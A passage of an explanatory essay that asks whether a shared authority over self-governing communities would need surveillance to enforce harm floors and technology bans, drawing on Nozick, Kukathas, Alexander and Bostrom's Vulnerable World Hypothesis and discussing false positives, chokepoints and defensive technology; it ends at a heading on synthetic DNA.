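# Surveillance and the enforcement of harm floors and technology bans in self-governing communities

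## What would a shared authority enforce, and why would it need to watch?

Several political thinkers have proposed splitting government into two layers. The lower layer consists of many self-governing communities, each with its own rules and its own territory or membership, and people live in the one whose rules suit them. One might be a monastic order, another a commune that shares all income, and another a town with almost no regulation of business. The upper layer is a single shared authority with a few limited powers. It leaves religion, property and sexual morals to the communities. Its main job is to stop them from attacking one another and to ensure that anyone who wants to leave a community can.

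Suppose a shared authority enforces exactly two rules. One is a technology restriction, a ban or limit on making or holding a technology that could cause mass harm outside the community, such as an engineered plague. The other is a harm floor, the minimum protection owed to every member of every community against killing, torture, slavery and child abuse. Either rule would do little good unless the authority could find out when someone breaks it, which seems to require watching people. Yet many people would join a separate community largely to be left alone.

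### Three versions of the arrangement

The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known version in Part III of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he called it a framework for utopia. He thinks people differ so much that no single community would be ideal for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and Moses alike, and that even if one were, nobody could design it by thought alone. He prefers what he calls a filter device, in which people found whatever communities they like, others join or leave, and the bad ones lose their members. The communities can be far stricter than the framework around them. One may restrict which books circulate, and a small communist community may require equal sharing from everyone who stays.

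Nozick's central authority stops communities from invading others and seizing their people or assets, settles disputes that communities cannot settle peacefully, and enforces each person's right to leave. He admits that this leaves much out. Some communities may try to keep their members ignorant of other places to live. Children pose a harder problem, and Nozick writes that someone must somehow make sure they learn of the alternatives, even if their home community would rather they did not. He does not say who would check, and Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* points out that he openly leaves this unresolved. Nozick also sets aside the question of how to control an authority strong enough to do its job, saying he has nothing special to add to the literature on federations and checks and balances.

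The political theorist Chandran Kukathas is warier of central authority. In *The Liberal Archipelago*, Kukathas (2003) describes a free society as an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions rather than a hierarchy of superior and subordinate authorities. Minority groups get no special rights in his view, but they may govern themselves illiberally, and, as Norton (2003) summarises the position in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, members who dislike this can leave. In the interview *Plato and Hobbes*, Kukathas presents the archipelago as a challenge to Plato's ship of state and Hobbes's Leviathan, both of which assume a closed society that nobody enters or leaves. The word "liberal" distinguishes it from Solzhenitsyn's Gulag archipelago, whose inhabitants were not free to move.

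In the same interview, Kukathas says he prefers norms of toleration to norms of justice. Under norms of justice, people work out what is right and then enforce it, while norms of toleration let them go on disagreeing and settle a question only from time to time. A harm floor is a norm of justice in this sense, so anyone who wants to add one to his archipelago has to explain why killing or child abuse should be one of the questions people settle.

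The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave a more concrete account of what the centre would do, in Slate Star Codex's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). In his thought experiment, a wizard reveals an unsettled archipelago and offers a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. The colonies then form a united government, UniGov, and each contributes to a common military, whose only job at first is to crush anyone who invades a neighbour. UniGov also stops externalities, the harms that one community's activity imposes on others. If some islands emit enough carbon to threaten the rest and refuse to stop, the military steps in. No community may broadcast media at another that does not want it. UniGov guarantees exit through embassies, enforces strict laws on child-rearing and makes every child attend a class about the other islands. Alexander calls this a pure case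 against which to compare existing societies. He does not propose it as a plan, because there is no empty frontier and most people are too attached to where they live to move for the sake of a policy.

The blog Survey & Range treats all three as reinventions of one model, along with the ideas of the poet Édouard Glissant and the "patchwork" of Nick Land and Curtis Yarvin. The three are similar, but their central authorities would need to know quite different amounts. Nozick's has to know whether anyone is stopping a person from leaving. Alexander's also has to know how parents on every island treat their children. None of the three restricts technology as such. The nearest thing is Alexander's rule on externalities, but his example, carbon, is an easy case. Carbon builds up over decades, outsiders can measure it, and UniGov can ask an island to stop before it sends soldiers, whereas an engineered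 virus may give no such warning.

### Whom each rule protects

A technology restriction protects outsiders. A plague from one island would kill mostly people on other islands, who never agreed to that island's rules and cannot escape the danger by moving. The restriction is therefore fairly easy to justify, even to those who care most about autonomy. It is the same kind of rule as Nozick's ban on invasion, and Kukathas's case for tolerating what a group does to its own members does not extend to endangering everyone else.

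A harm floor protects insiders, the members of a community, from the community and from one another. The community can reply that these are its own people, that they live by rules they accept, and that those who object may leave. It has no such reply in the case of plague. The reply is weak for a small child or a prisoner. It has some force for an adult who knew what he was joining, though the versions differ on how much. Nozick thought that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery, which a floor that forbids slavery would not allow.

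Even a very thin rule would require a shared authority to police both threats between communities and violence within them. In *Can a Liberal Society Tolerate Illiberal Elements?*, Kukathas (2001) imagines a "Federation of Liberty" that condemns aggression, defined as starting the use or threat of physical violence against someone's person or property. The definition makes no exception for relatives, so it covers a man who beats his wife at home as well as an island that threatens its neighbours with a weapon. To enforce the ban in both cases, the Federation would need to know what happens inside homes as well as who has fleets and arsenals.

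How much a shared authority needs to know depends on how broadly its floor defines harm. Alexander separates a strict principle of harm, under which government acts only against violence and theft, from a loose one that also covers indirect harms, such as tobacco advertising or media that erode trust. He thinks hardly anyone wants to live by the strict principle alone, but that the loose one restarts the fights over virtue that liberalism was meant to end, because almost any practice harms somebody indirectly. A floor that forbids bad influences would also give officials a reason to look at everything, whereas one that forbids torture gives them something narrow to look for.

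### Why a rule needs a way of finding out

Tern Island is an invented community of three thousand people, most of them members of one strict church. They farm, teach their children at home, admit few visitors and run a small laboratory that makes vaccines for their sheep. The community has accepted both rules.

Two technicians in the laboratory start altering a virus so that it will spread between people, using equipment they have for legitimate work. The ferry and the sheep injections continue as usual, and nobody else on the island knows about the project. If the shared authority learns of it only when people on other islands fall ill, the technology restriction has failed to protect them.

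The same winter, a farmer locks his sixteen-year-old niece in an outbuilding for weeks at a time because she has said she wants to leave. Her family know and approve, and the neighbours believe she is unwell. She formally has the right to be free of abuse and to leave, but nobody with the power to enforce those rights knows she is locked up.

Heavier penalties cannot make up for this ignorance. Let *G* be what a violator gains, *F* what the penalty would cost him, and *p* the chance that the authority finds out. Someone who weighs costs and benefits will keep the rule when

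*p* × *F* > *G*.

If the farmer would accept at most one year in prison to keep control over his niece, and the sentence is ten years, any chance of discovery above one in ten should deter him. No sentence will deter him if the chance is zero. In Alexander's story, UniGov burns the city of anyone who uses even the slightest coercion to keep a person from leaving. That makes the penalty *F* enormous, but it probably also lowers the chance of discovery *p*, since every neighbour who suspects the farmer has a strong reason to keep quiet.

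The inequality also shows how enforcing a harm floor differs from enforcing a technology ban. A moderate risk of being caught may deter the farmer, so an authority that catches a fair share of abusers also protects potential victims it never meets. Finding the niece after the abuse has begun still spares her further abuse. The technicians, however, may be willing to die for their project, in which case no value of *F* would deter them, and discovering the project after the release would be too late for the people they infect. The authority therefore needs to discover nearly all such projects before a release. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued from cases of this kind that a civilisation might need near-universal surveillance to survive.

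### Four ways of finding out

Writers on these questions often use "monitoring" for several different activities, and the differences decide how much a community gives up.

*Surveillance* is continuous or routine observation of people without prior suspicion of a particular person. A camera in every kitchen on Tern Island would be surveillance, and so would a program that reads all the islanders' letters. Surveillance might catch both the farmer and the technicians. It would also record three thousand people who have done nothing, and some of them would be false positives, innocent people flagged as violators.

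*Verification* is a wider term for checking, by any method, whether people are keeping a stated rule. Surveillance can be one method, but an auditor can also verify compliance without observing anyone, for example by comparing the laboratory's purchases of growth medium with the number of vaccine doses it produced. Verification starts from an answerable question, such as whether this laboratory is working on a forbidden virus, while surveillance need not start from a question.

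An *inspection* is a visit, limited in time and place, by someone with a right of access. The authority might inspect the laboratory once a year, or at short notice when another island suspects a violation. Inspections can become surveillance. An official who visits every house on the island each Monday is observing people routinely, whether or not anyone suspects them.

With a *complaint*, the information comes from someone who is already there. The authority acts only after the niece gets a letter out or a neighbour reports what he has heard. Natural Rights Libertarian contrasts this approach with standing regulation in the case of schooling. A law requiring every community to educate its children would need an agency to set standards and enforce them everywhere. The blog argues instead for letting people who received no adequate education sue their parents or the community's leaders once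 they are adults, so that the state gets involved only where someone alleges a concrete harm. This is much less intrusive, but the child has already lost the education by the time any court hears about it, and has to find a court without having been taught about courts.

### The argument against the arrangement

The difficulty can now take the form of an argument.

1. The arrangement is worth having only if the communities keep their autonomy and the shared authority enforces both rules in all of them.
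2. The authority can enforce a rule only if it can discover violations in time to do something about them.
3. People can build a banned technology in secret, and the authority can discover them in time only through surveillance of every community.
4. People can abuse insiders in secret, and the authority can discover this in time only through surveillance of every community.
5. Surveillance of every community destroys the communities' autonomy.
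6. So the authority cannot both enforce the two rules and leave the communities their autonomy, and the arrangement is not worth having.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premises 3 and 4 are independent, and either one is enough, together with the rest, to reach the conclusion. A reader tolerant enough to drop the harm floor from premise 1 still has to answer premise 3, and a perfect method for finding secret laboratories would not help the niece. The weakest part of both premises is the word "only". A banned technology may depend on a chokepoint, which is a scarce material, machine or supplier that nobody can build it without. The authority can then watch the supplier and leave the islands alone. With abuse there is no supplier to watch, but the victim usually knows about it.

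Premise 2 is hard to deny outright, but easy to read too much into. To deter the farmer, the authority needs a fair chance of discovering him, which is far less than certainty.

Three arguments support premise 5. Alexander lets every community decide how much informational contact it has with the rest of the world, and forbids anyone to force more on it. He was thinking of unwanted broadcasts, but his rule as worded would also cover unwanted observers. Surveillance would also worsen the problem that Nozick put aside, because officials who can see everything on Tern Island can punish things that neither rule forbids, and the islanders would have to trust them not to. And inspectors with standing access to every home would bring back something close to the hierarchy that Kukathas set out to replace. But the premise treats all surveillance as equally destructive, and the islanders probably would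 not. A community could reasonably accept a camera over the laboratory bench, where two technicians work, and refuse one in the farmhouse kitchen, where a family prays.

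## Does dangerous technology make universal surveillance necessary?

The best-known case for premise 3, that only surveillance of every community can reveal a banned technology in time, comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by Nick Bostrom, the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls through luck rather than careful policy, and he notes that nobody can put a drawn ball back.

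### The hypothesis

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has moved far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for more than a decade. That falls well short of extinction, but 15 per cent is more than double the combined share of humanity that died in the two world wars and the Spanish flu.

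The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that over 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. The world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems. And people's motives vary widely. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. An archipelago of self-governing communities would coordinate better than today's world, since its shared authority could bind everyone to a single ban. But it would have the same mixture of people, and its authority would know less about what people were doing than most present governments do.

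Bostrom's main illustration is a counterfactual history he calls "easy nukes", in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In the counterfactual, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would want to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. The government could confiscate window panes, but broken glass would remain everywhere. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. In Bostrom's optimistic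 version, the survivors live without glass or electricity, under constant police raids and networks of paid informants.

Bostrom calls this a Type-1 vulnerability: a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilisation with it. The more destructive the technology is, the less easy it has to be to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen in a year that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. The technicians' virus on Tern Island might be comparable to that pathogen.

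Bostrom's other types matter less here because cameras in people's homes would mostly not help with them. In "safe first strike" (Type-2a), a few powerful states can each destroy their rivals by attacking first, and fear pushes them to do it. Bostrom suspects that stronger domestic surveillance could even make such a war more likely, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states with firm control over their own people. In "worse global warming" (Type-2b), millions of people each do a little damage for ordinary reasons such as saving money. As with Alexander's carbon-emitting islands, the authority can act after the fact, and it does not matter much if a few polluters escape. In Type-0, scientists acting in good faith set off a disaster by accident, such as a physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter. Watching them more closely would not help, because they would only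 be seen doing their normal work. Bostrom does think some Type-2b cases might call for surveillance, such as an invention that let criminal gangs grow without limit, but his case for watching everyone rests mainly on Type-1.

### Why milder measures might not be enough

An authority facing easy nukes would try other measures before watching everyone, and Bostrom considers most of them. It could try to suppress the dangerous information, but others would rediscover it, and an author rejected by one journal can publish on a personal web page. Attempts at suppression can also backfire. Scientists' argument over whether to publish certain avian flu results probably drew more attention to the results than publication would have.

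Controlling materials works well for real nuclear weapons because fissile material is scarce. It fails when the ingredients are already widespread in the economy by the time somebody thinks of making a weapon from them. Even certain capture would not deter the residual, just as it would not deter the technicians on Tern Island. Bostrom thinks halting technological development altogether would itself be a catastrophe.

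Bostrom also expects little from reducing the number of people who want to destroy things. Halving their number would not help much if one person is enough, and he estimates that it would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The estimate reflects uncertainty about how destructive the technology will be. A new technology might let an average person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, and Bostrom treats these as roughly equally likely. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation therefore ranges over about four powers of ten. Halving the number of willing attackers is a shift of log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, on that scale, which is 7.5 per cent of its length.

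This shows that no milder measure is a *general* solution, one that would work whatever ball came out of the urn, but that isn't enough to establish Premise 3. Restricting access to fissile material is no general solution either, yet it has done a great deal to keep nuclear weapons out of private hands. Bostrom accepts the point and recommends starting with targeted measures: background checks on staff in certain laboratories, better protection for whistleblowers, and DNA synthesis provided as a service by a few closely monitored companies instead of machines anyone can buy. On Tern Island, the obvious first step would be to screen the two technicians and record what they do with their equipment. Premise 3 is true of a black ball that people can make at home from common materials, but nobody knows whether one exists.

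### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what intensive surveillance might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the feed to a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station, who can ask the wearer for an explanation, request a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or the police. People may take off the tag only in places covered by other sensors, which include most buildings. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian names on purpose.

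Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring the entire world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He does not predict when, or whether, the cost will fall that far. At that price, monitoring Tern Island's three thousand people would cost $420,000 a year, and would presumably find the farmer's niece in her outbuilding. Monitoring 8 billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. Bostrom thinks the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

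That side benefit could matter politically. Bostrom lists the prevention of child abuse among the conveniences likely to make surveillance more intrusive over time. But his argument from devastation supports only the ability to suppress acts that almost everyone strongly condemns and that could ruin civilisation. If an authority installed the tags to stop plagues, it would need a separate justification for each further use, such as enforcing the harm floor or monitoring church attendance.

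### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for more surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He regards its truth as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages of surveillance and world government because they are already well known, and he warns readers not to infer that he finds them weak. Readers often take him to be recommending the Panopticon, but Cherwell, the Oxford student newspaper, quotes him in *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor* as saying that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

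He is partly responsible for the misreading. The policy implications listed on the paper's first page include the claim that a general capacity to deal with Type-1 black balls "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". This is consistent with his caveats, since we could need surveillance for that capacity and still decide that the capacity isn't worth having. But a hurried policymaker could easily miss that the surveillance is needed only if we want the capacity.

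### Would a community that refused be delinquent?

Bostrom is more forceful about states that decline to take part. He imagines a biotechnological black ball so powerful that a single malicious use could start a pandemic that kills billions. He writes that it would then be unacceptable for even one state to lack the machinery for continuous surveillance and control of its citizens. He calls a state that refuses because it values personal freedom, or because its constitution protects privacy, a "delinquent member of the international community". He compares such a state, even one with otherwise admirable institutions, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

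Suppose the elders of Tern Island refuse the tags because they object to cameras at prayer. If one islander with common materials could kill billions, and only the tags could stop him, the refusal is hard to defend. Even if every islander agreed to it, it would be no easier to defend, because the danger falls on outsiders.

However, Bostrom adds that a state could instead use "whatever other mechanisms are necessary" to prevent malicious use with virtually perfect reliability. A community is therefore delinquent if it leaves the danger in place, and refusing cameras makes it delinquent only when nothing else would remove the danger. If the virus requires a laboratory, Tern Island can close its laboratory and buy sheep vaccine from a neighbour. A monastery that has never had laboratory equipment might have nothing to close. Since communities could make the other islands safe in different ways,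 the shared authority would have good reason to let each choose the one it minds least. Communities would lose this choice if the weapon could be made in a kitchen, since no community can give up kitchens.

### One disaster among a thousand communities

There is also an argument from numbers. Bostrom notes that when many actors each have some independent chance of doing a thing, the chance that at least one of them does it approaches certainty as their number grows. Suppose there are 1,000 communities, that each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster that devastates everyone, and that these chances are independent. Each community avoids disaster in a given year with probability 0.999, so the chance of at least one disaster is

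1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or about 63 per cent a year. The risk per community is invented, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Yearly risk in each of 1,000 communities | Chance of at least one disaster in a year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 1% | 9.5% |

To bring the total down to 1 per cent a year, each community would have to keep its own risk to about one in 100,000. No community could confirm from its own history that it had done so. Even if nothing had gone wrong on Tern Island in two hundred years, the authority would have little basis for judging whether the island's yearly risk was one in 1,000 or one in 100,000.

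The assumption of independence also matters. If publishing a dangerous recipe raised the danger everywhere at once, disasters would cluster in the same years. The average would still be one disaster a year, but more years would pass without any. In the extreme case, where either every community has a disaster or none does, the chance of a disaster somewhere falls to 0.1 per cent a year.

If would-be attackers are a fixed fraction of humanity, 8 billion people include the same number of them under one government or a thousand, so dividing people into communities does not in itself create the danger. When a community splits in half, each half has half the original risk. Self-government increases the danger only if communities police themselves worse than a single state would, or if a doomsday sect gets its own territory and no outsiders inspect it.

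If 999 communities eliminated their risk and one stayed at 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of disaster over a century would be about 9.5 per cent, which is far lower than before but still high. Attackers can also move. Bostrom observes that because countries have different rules on who may handle dangerous pathogens, bad actors can choose the country with the laxest. In an archipelago, the shared authority guarantees everyone's right to leave, so it would also protect a plotter's move to the island with the least scrutiny, raising the holdout's risk well above 0.1 per cent a year.

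### A thousand innocent people for every plotter

Even an authority with cameras everywhere has to work out which of the people on camera are dangerous. Bostrom calls it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual. Take exactly one in a million among 8 billion people, which gives 8,000 plotters. Suppose a detector catches all of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. That would be an impressively accurate detector, but 0.1 per cent of nearly 8 billion is about 8 million people, so it flags roughly 1,000 innocent people for each plotter. The chance that a flagged person is a plotter is

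8,000 / (8,000 + 8,000,000) ≈ 0.1 per cent.

On an island of three thousand people, the same detector would flag three innocent islanders on average. About 997 in every thousand such islands would have no plotter.

Bostrom expects that after easy nukes had ruined a few great cities, there would be strong public support for jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The detector in the example would flag a thousand innocent people for every plotter, ten times as many. To reach Bostrom's ratio, it would have to flag only one innocent person in 10,000, and the authority would still be holding 800,000 innocent people to hold 8,000 plotters.

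The example also assumes that the detector checks each person once, whereas a freedom tag would monitor its wearer all day. If the tag wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of innocent wearers each day, and errors were independent from day to day, about 31 per cent of them would be flagged at least once within a year.

A flag need not lead to prison. In the Panopticon, a flagged person is first questioned. Bostrom also suggests showing an anonymised clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens and passing it to the authorities only if at least ten think it needs investigation. If a second check also wrongly passed on only 0.1 per cent of innocent people, it would reduce the 8 million innocent people flagged to 8,000, or one per plotter. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. The software would flag a vet handling a live virus for good reasons, and most of the hundred citizens would probably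 find the vet suspicious too.

The detector would also miss some plotters, and the weapons that make the best case for surveillance leave the least room for such errors. If it caught 99 per cent of the 8,000, 80 would get through. If each could destroy a city, that would be terrible, but civilisation might survive, whereas if each could start a pandemic that kills billions, the system would have failed. The authority could make the detector more sensitive, but then it would flag more innocent people.

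### How many people want to destroy the world?

Both sums depend on how many people would do such a thing, and Bostrom gives no data for his figure of one in a million. He argues that people vary so much that a tiny fraction will choose almost any act, however self-defeating, out of hatred, delusion, revenge or curiosity. He also cites the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist network Al-Qaeda, which both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

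His figure may be too high, at least for the worst acts. Most terrorists want something, such as territory or a change of government, that they would lose if civilisation ended. Some of them can be bargained with. Fewer want destruction for its own sake, and those who do may find it harder to recruit skilled people and keep them working together.

A plotter also needs the training and access to make a weapon. Suppose only one person in 10,000 has them for a particular pathogen, and that these people are no more or less likely than anyone else to plot an attack. Then 800,000 people worldwide could make it, and the expected number of plotters among them is 0.8. A detector with the same error rate would flag 800 innocent scientists instead of 8 million members of the public, and the authority could leave the farmers on Tern Island alone. Bostrom similarly notes that a new technology may need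 specialised equipment for its first few years, when closer screening of laboratory staff could buy time. But he adds that the technology may then become easier to use. If anyone could make the weapon, even one willing person in a billion would mean eight people.

The authority's actions may also change the residual. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to treating it as a fixed group of people. He argues that totalitarianism helps to produce such people, and names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Expanding surveillance could produce a creeping totalitarianism that radicalises more people, whose existence would then seem to justify still more surveillance.

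In a simple model, if surveillance stops a share *c* of plots but multiplies the number of plotters by *k*, the number of successful plots changes by a factor of (1 − *c*) × *k*. A system that stops half of all plots therefore does no good if it doubles the number of plotters, while one that stops 99 per cent still helps unless plotters become a hundred times more common. This makes Ćirković's worry a stronger objection to partial surveillance, which is what a shared authority would probably end up with in communities that resent it. His evidence that surveillance increases the number of plotters is a novel and studies of totalitarian ideology, and he doesn't estimate the size of the increase.

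### Perhaps the world is friendly

Someone may also doubt that there are any black balls. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) proposes a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition continues. He believed this for most of his life, and thinks many technology enthusiasts still assume it without argument. He regards the two hypotheses as positions on a continuum, with other possibilities besides them. Both can be true, because Bostrom sets a lower threshold for devastation. A technology that would almost certainly kill a fifth of humanity, but never everyone, would meet that threshold, and the world could still be friendly in Nielsen's sense.

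One argument for friendliness is that if there were an easy way to destroy everything, it would already have happened by accident. Nielsen thinks this underestimates deliberate search. Natural processes combine matter more or less at random and in billions of years have produced only a minute fraction of the possible combinations, whereas someone who understands chemistry can go straight to the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains under a thin protective coating, where nobody has ever seen a fire. Once the inhabitants learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a spark, one of them could set the sands alight, and the fire would spread because magnesium burns in carbon dioxide. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example makes it plausible that a civilisation could be vulnerable without suspecting it.

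Nielsen also doubts that anyone can test either hypothesis in the usual way, because they concern all possible future technologies and the danger of each depends on what else exists when it arrives. Fire, for example, is much less of a threat in a city with fire engines and building codes. The shared authority therefore cannot measure how likely the danger that would justify surveillance is, while the harms of surveillance are fairly certain. Nielsen is not persuaded that the Panopticon would be worth it. He suspects there are other ways out, though he does not say which is most promising, and he asks whether surveillance could be designed so that it demonstrably protects liberty.

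### The risk of lasting tyranny

The Panopticon could itself cause a disaster. Bostrom acknowledges that it could help despots put down rebellions and let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a bad enough ideology captured it, the government might never again allow the experiments that could show people a better way. In an archipelago, those experiments are the main reason for having separate communities. Nozick's filter works only if people can found a community that the authorities find strange or distasteful, and they are less likely to try if every early meeting is recorded.

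Bostrom first replies that a system like the Panopticon would take years to build, while a blogger might one day explain how to turn a new laboratory result into a weapon, leaving hours or days to respond. The authority could therefore build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. He concedes that this would also be dangerous, and quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the police could activate only with a warrant. The police might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would still be there when someone worse, or someone in a panic, took over.

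To reduce this danger, Bostrom suggests that several independent parties should have to approve the system before it can operate, and that officials should receive only the information they legitimately need. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more brutal one begun in a crisis. That is possible, but many emergency powers have outlasted the emergency, and a standby system would leave a future government with less to build. Finally, he argues that protection against Type-1 threats might be worth even a net increase in the risk of tyranny.

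Whether universal surveillance is worth accepting depends on quantities nobody has measured. Suppose it lowers the yearly chance of devastation by *d* and raises the yearly chance of permanent tyranny by *t*, and the two outcomes are equally bad. Then surveillance is worthwhile only if *d* exceeds *t* by enough to outweigh the harm it does people in ordinary years. In a world with easy nukes, *d* would be enormous. If the only dangerous pathogens needed rare skills and equipment, targeted controls might already have removed most of the risk, and *t* could exceed *d*. Ćirković would rather start with other measures, but agrees that something like the Panopticon could turn out to be necessary if humanity is unlucky enough.

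### Defence instead of detection

Another approach is to make the weapon less harmful, so that it matters less if the authority fails to find everyone who builds it. Bostrom calls the general principle differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. His examples of protective technologies include disease monitoring, public health capacity and better air filtration. Nielsen sees considerable overlap with d/acc, a programme to accelerate technologies that protect people, proposed by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The *d* stands for "defensive", among other things.

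If each person infected with a virus would on average infect four others, the outbreak will shrink when more than three-quarters of transmissions are blocked. Air filters, masks and vaccines can each block some of them, and they work even if nobody knows who released the virus or was watching that person beforehand. The elders of Tern Island would probably prefer a filter in the church to a camera, although they might object to compulsory vaccination.

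Attackers do have some advantages. A virus needs only one release in one place, but filters have to be running nearly everywhere when it happens. Even if the filters are invented at the same time as the weapon, they protect no one until they are installed. A vaccine that most communities cannot afford will not stop a virus that costs almost nothing to spread. Some weapons may also have no good defence. Bostrom thinks nuclear weapons may be an example, and that attackers may keep the advantage permanently for some technologies.

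A defender of Bostrom could also reply that if filters would save civilisation, the virus was not a black ball, because a black ball devastates civilisation by default. This is correct by definition, but it doesn't help an authority decide what to do. The same virus could be a black ball without filters and a grey one with them, and the authority has some control over whether there are filters.

Someone also has to pay for defence, and Nielsen argues that markets supply too little of it. If Tern Island filters the air in its church, it protects people on every island its members visit, but bears the whole cost itself. He thinks Bostrom and Buterin both leave this problem unsolved. One standard remedy is a tax on technologies that endanger others. A shared authority could collect such a tax, or a levy from each community, and spend the money on filters and vaccines. It would need to know each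 community's rough size and its industries, which is much less than it would learn from cameras.

It would also need some idea of what to defend against. Ćirković proposes mapping the space of possible technologies in advance, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that people can identify black-ball technologies and avoid developing them. He thinks sceptics who call this impossible bear the burden of proof, because experts have so often wrongly declared things impossible. But a good map of the most dangerous technologies would also help the apocalyptic residual, and Bostrom warns that risk assessment can create hazards by revealing what is possible. Broad defences such as cleaner indoor air avoid some of this difficulty, because they work against many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

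## Can a ban work by monitoring only scarce materials, machines and suppliers?

Air filters limit the harm a released weapon does. An authority can also try to stop people from building the weapon by controlling something every builder needs. If a thousand communities must all buy the same machine from one of three manufacturers, the authority can monitor the manufacturers instead of the communities. Premise 3 is false where such a chokepoint exists, because the authority can discover a banned technology without surveilling every community.

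### What makes a chokepoint work

An input works as a chokepoint only if it meets four conditions. Builders must be unable to build without it. It must have few producers, because the authority has to check all of them and one careless producer can supply everyone. Production must be hard to hide, or a community could start its own in secret. And there must be no cheap substitute, including one that nobody has looked for yet. This last condition is hard to confirm in advance, since an input may seem indispensable only because it has always been easy to buy, and restricting it gives people a reason to look for something else.

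Where the conditions hold, controls flag far fewer innocent people than cameras would. If 100,000 laboratories bought a controlled input and suppliers' checks wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of them, about 100 laboratories would be flagged. An equally accurate detector that watched everyone would wrongly flag 8 million people. A supplier can also ask a laboratory's buyer what the material is for, and most buyers will have an answer that their employer can confirm, whereas a farmer whose hand movements look odd on camera may have nobody to vouch for him.

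### Fissile material

Nuclear weapons meet these conditions unusually well. No common material can replace plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes specialised equipment and a large industrial site, so producers are few and fairly easy to find. Exporting countries can therefore do much of the enforcement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites these controls as precedents for its proposal on AI. Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restrict exports of fissile material and of equipment designed to produce it, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, limits sales of related technology. Inspectors check declared nuclear sites, but enforcement doesn't require searching private homes.

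The record on nuclear weapons is good. Bostrom noted in 2019 that only nine states had them and that, as far as anyone knew, no private group ever had. He partly credits treaties and other efforts against proliferation, though the difficulty of making the material for a weapon would probably have stopped most private groups anyway.

Control of fissile material did not stop large states from building nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States did, and Bostrom thinks it would have needed only another year or two without its spies. A country with enough money and engineers can build its own enrichment plant, but three thousand farmers on Tern Island could not. Such control might therefore work better in an archipelago of small communities than it has among large states, unless some communities grew as large as states.

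Monitoring would work less well if uranium were easier to enrich. Bostrom would discourage research on laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium with lasers, because any method that needs less energy or a smaller plant removes a barrier to making weapons. He doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would be worth that risk.

### Synthetic DNA

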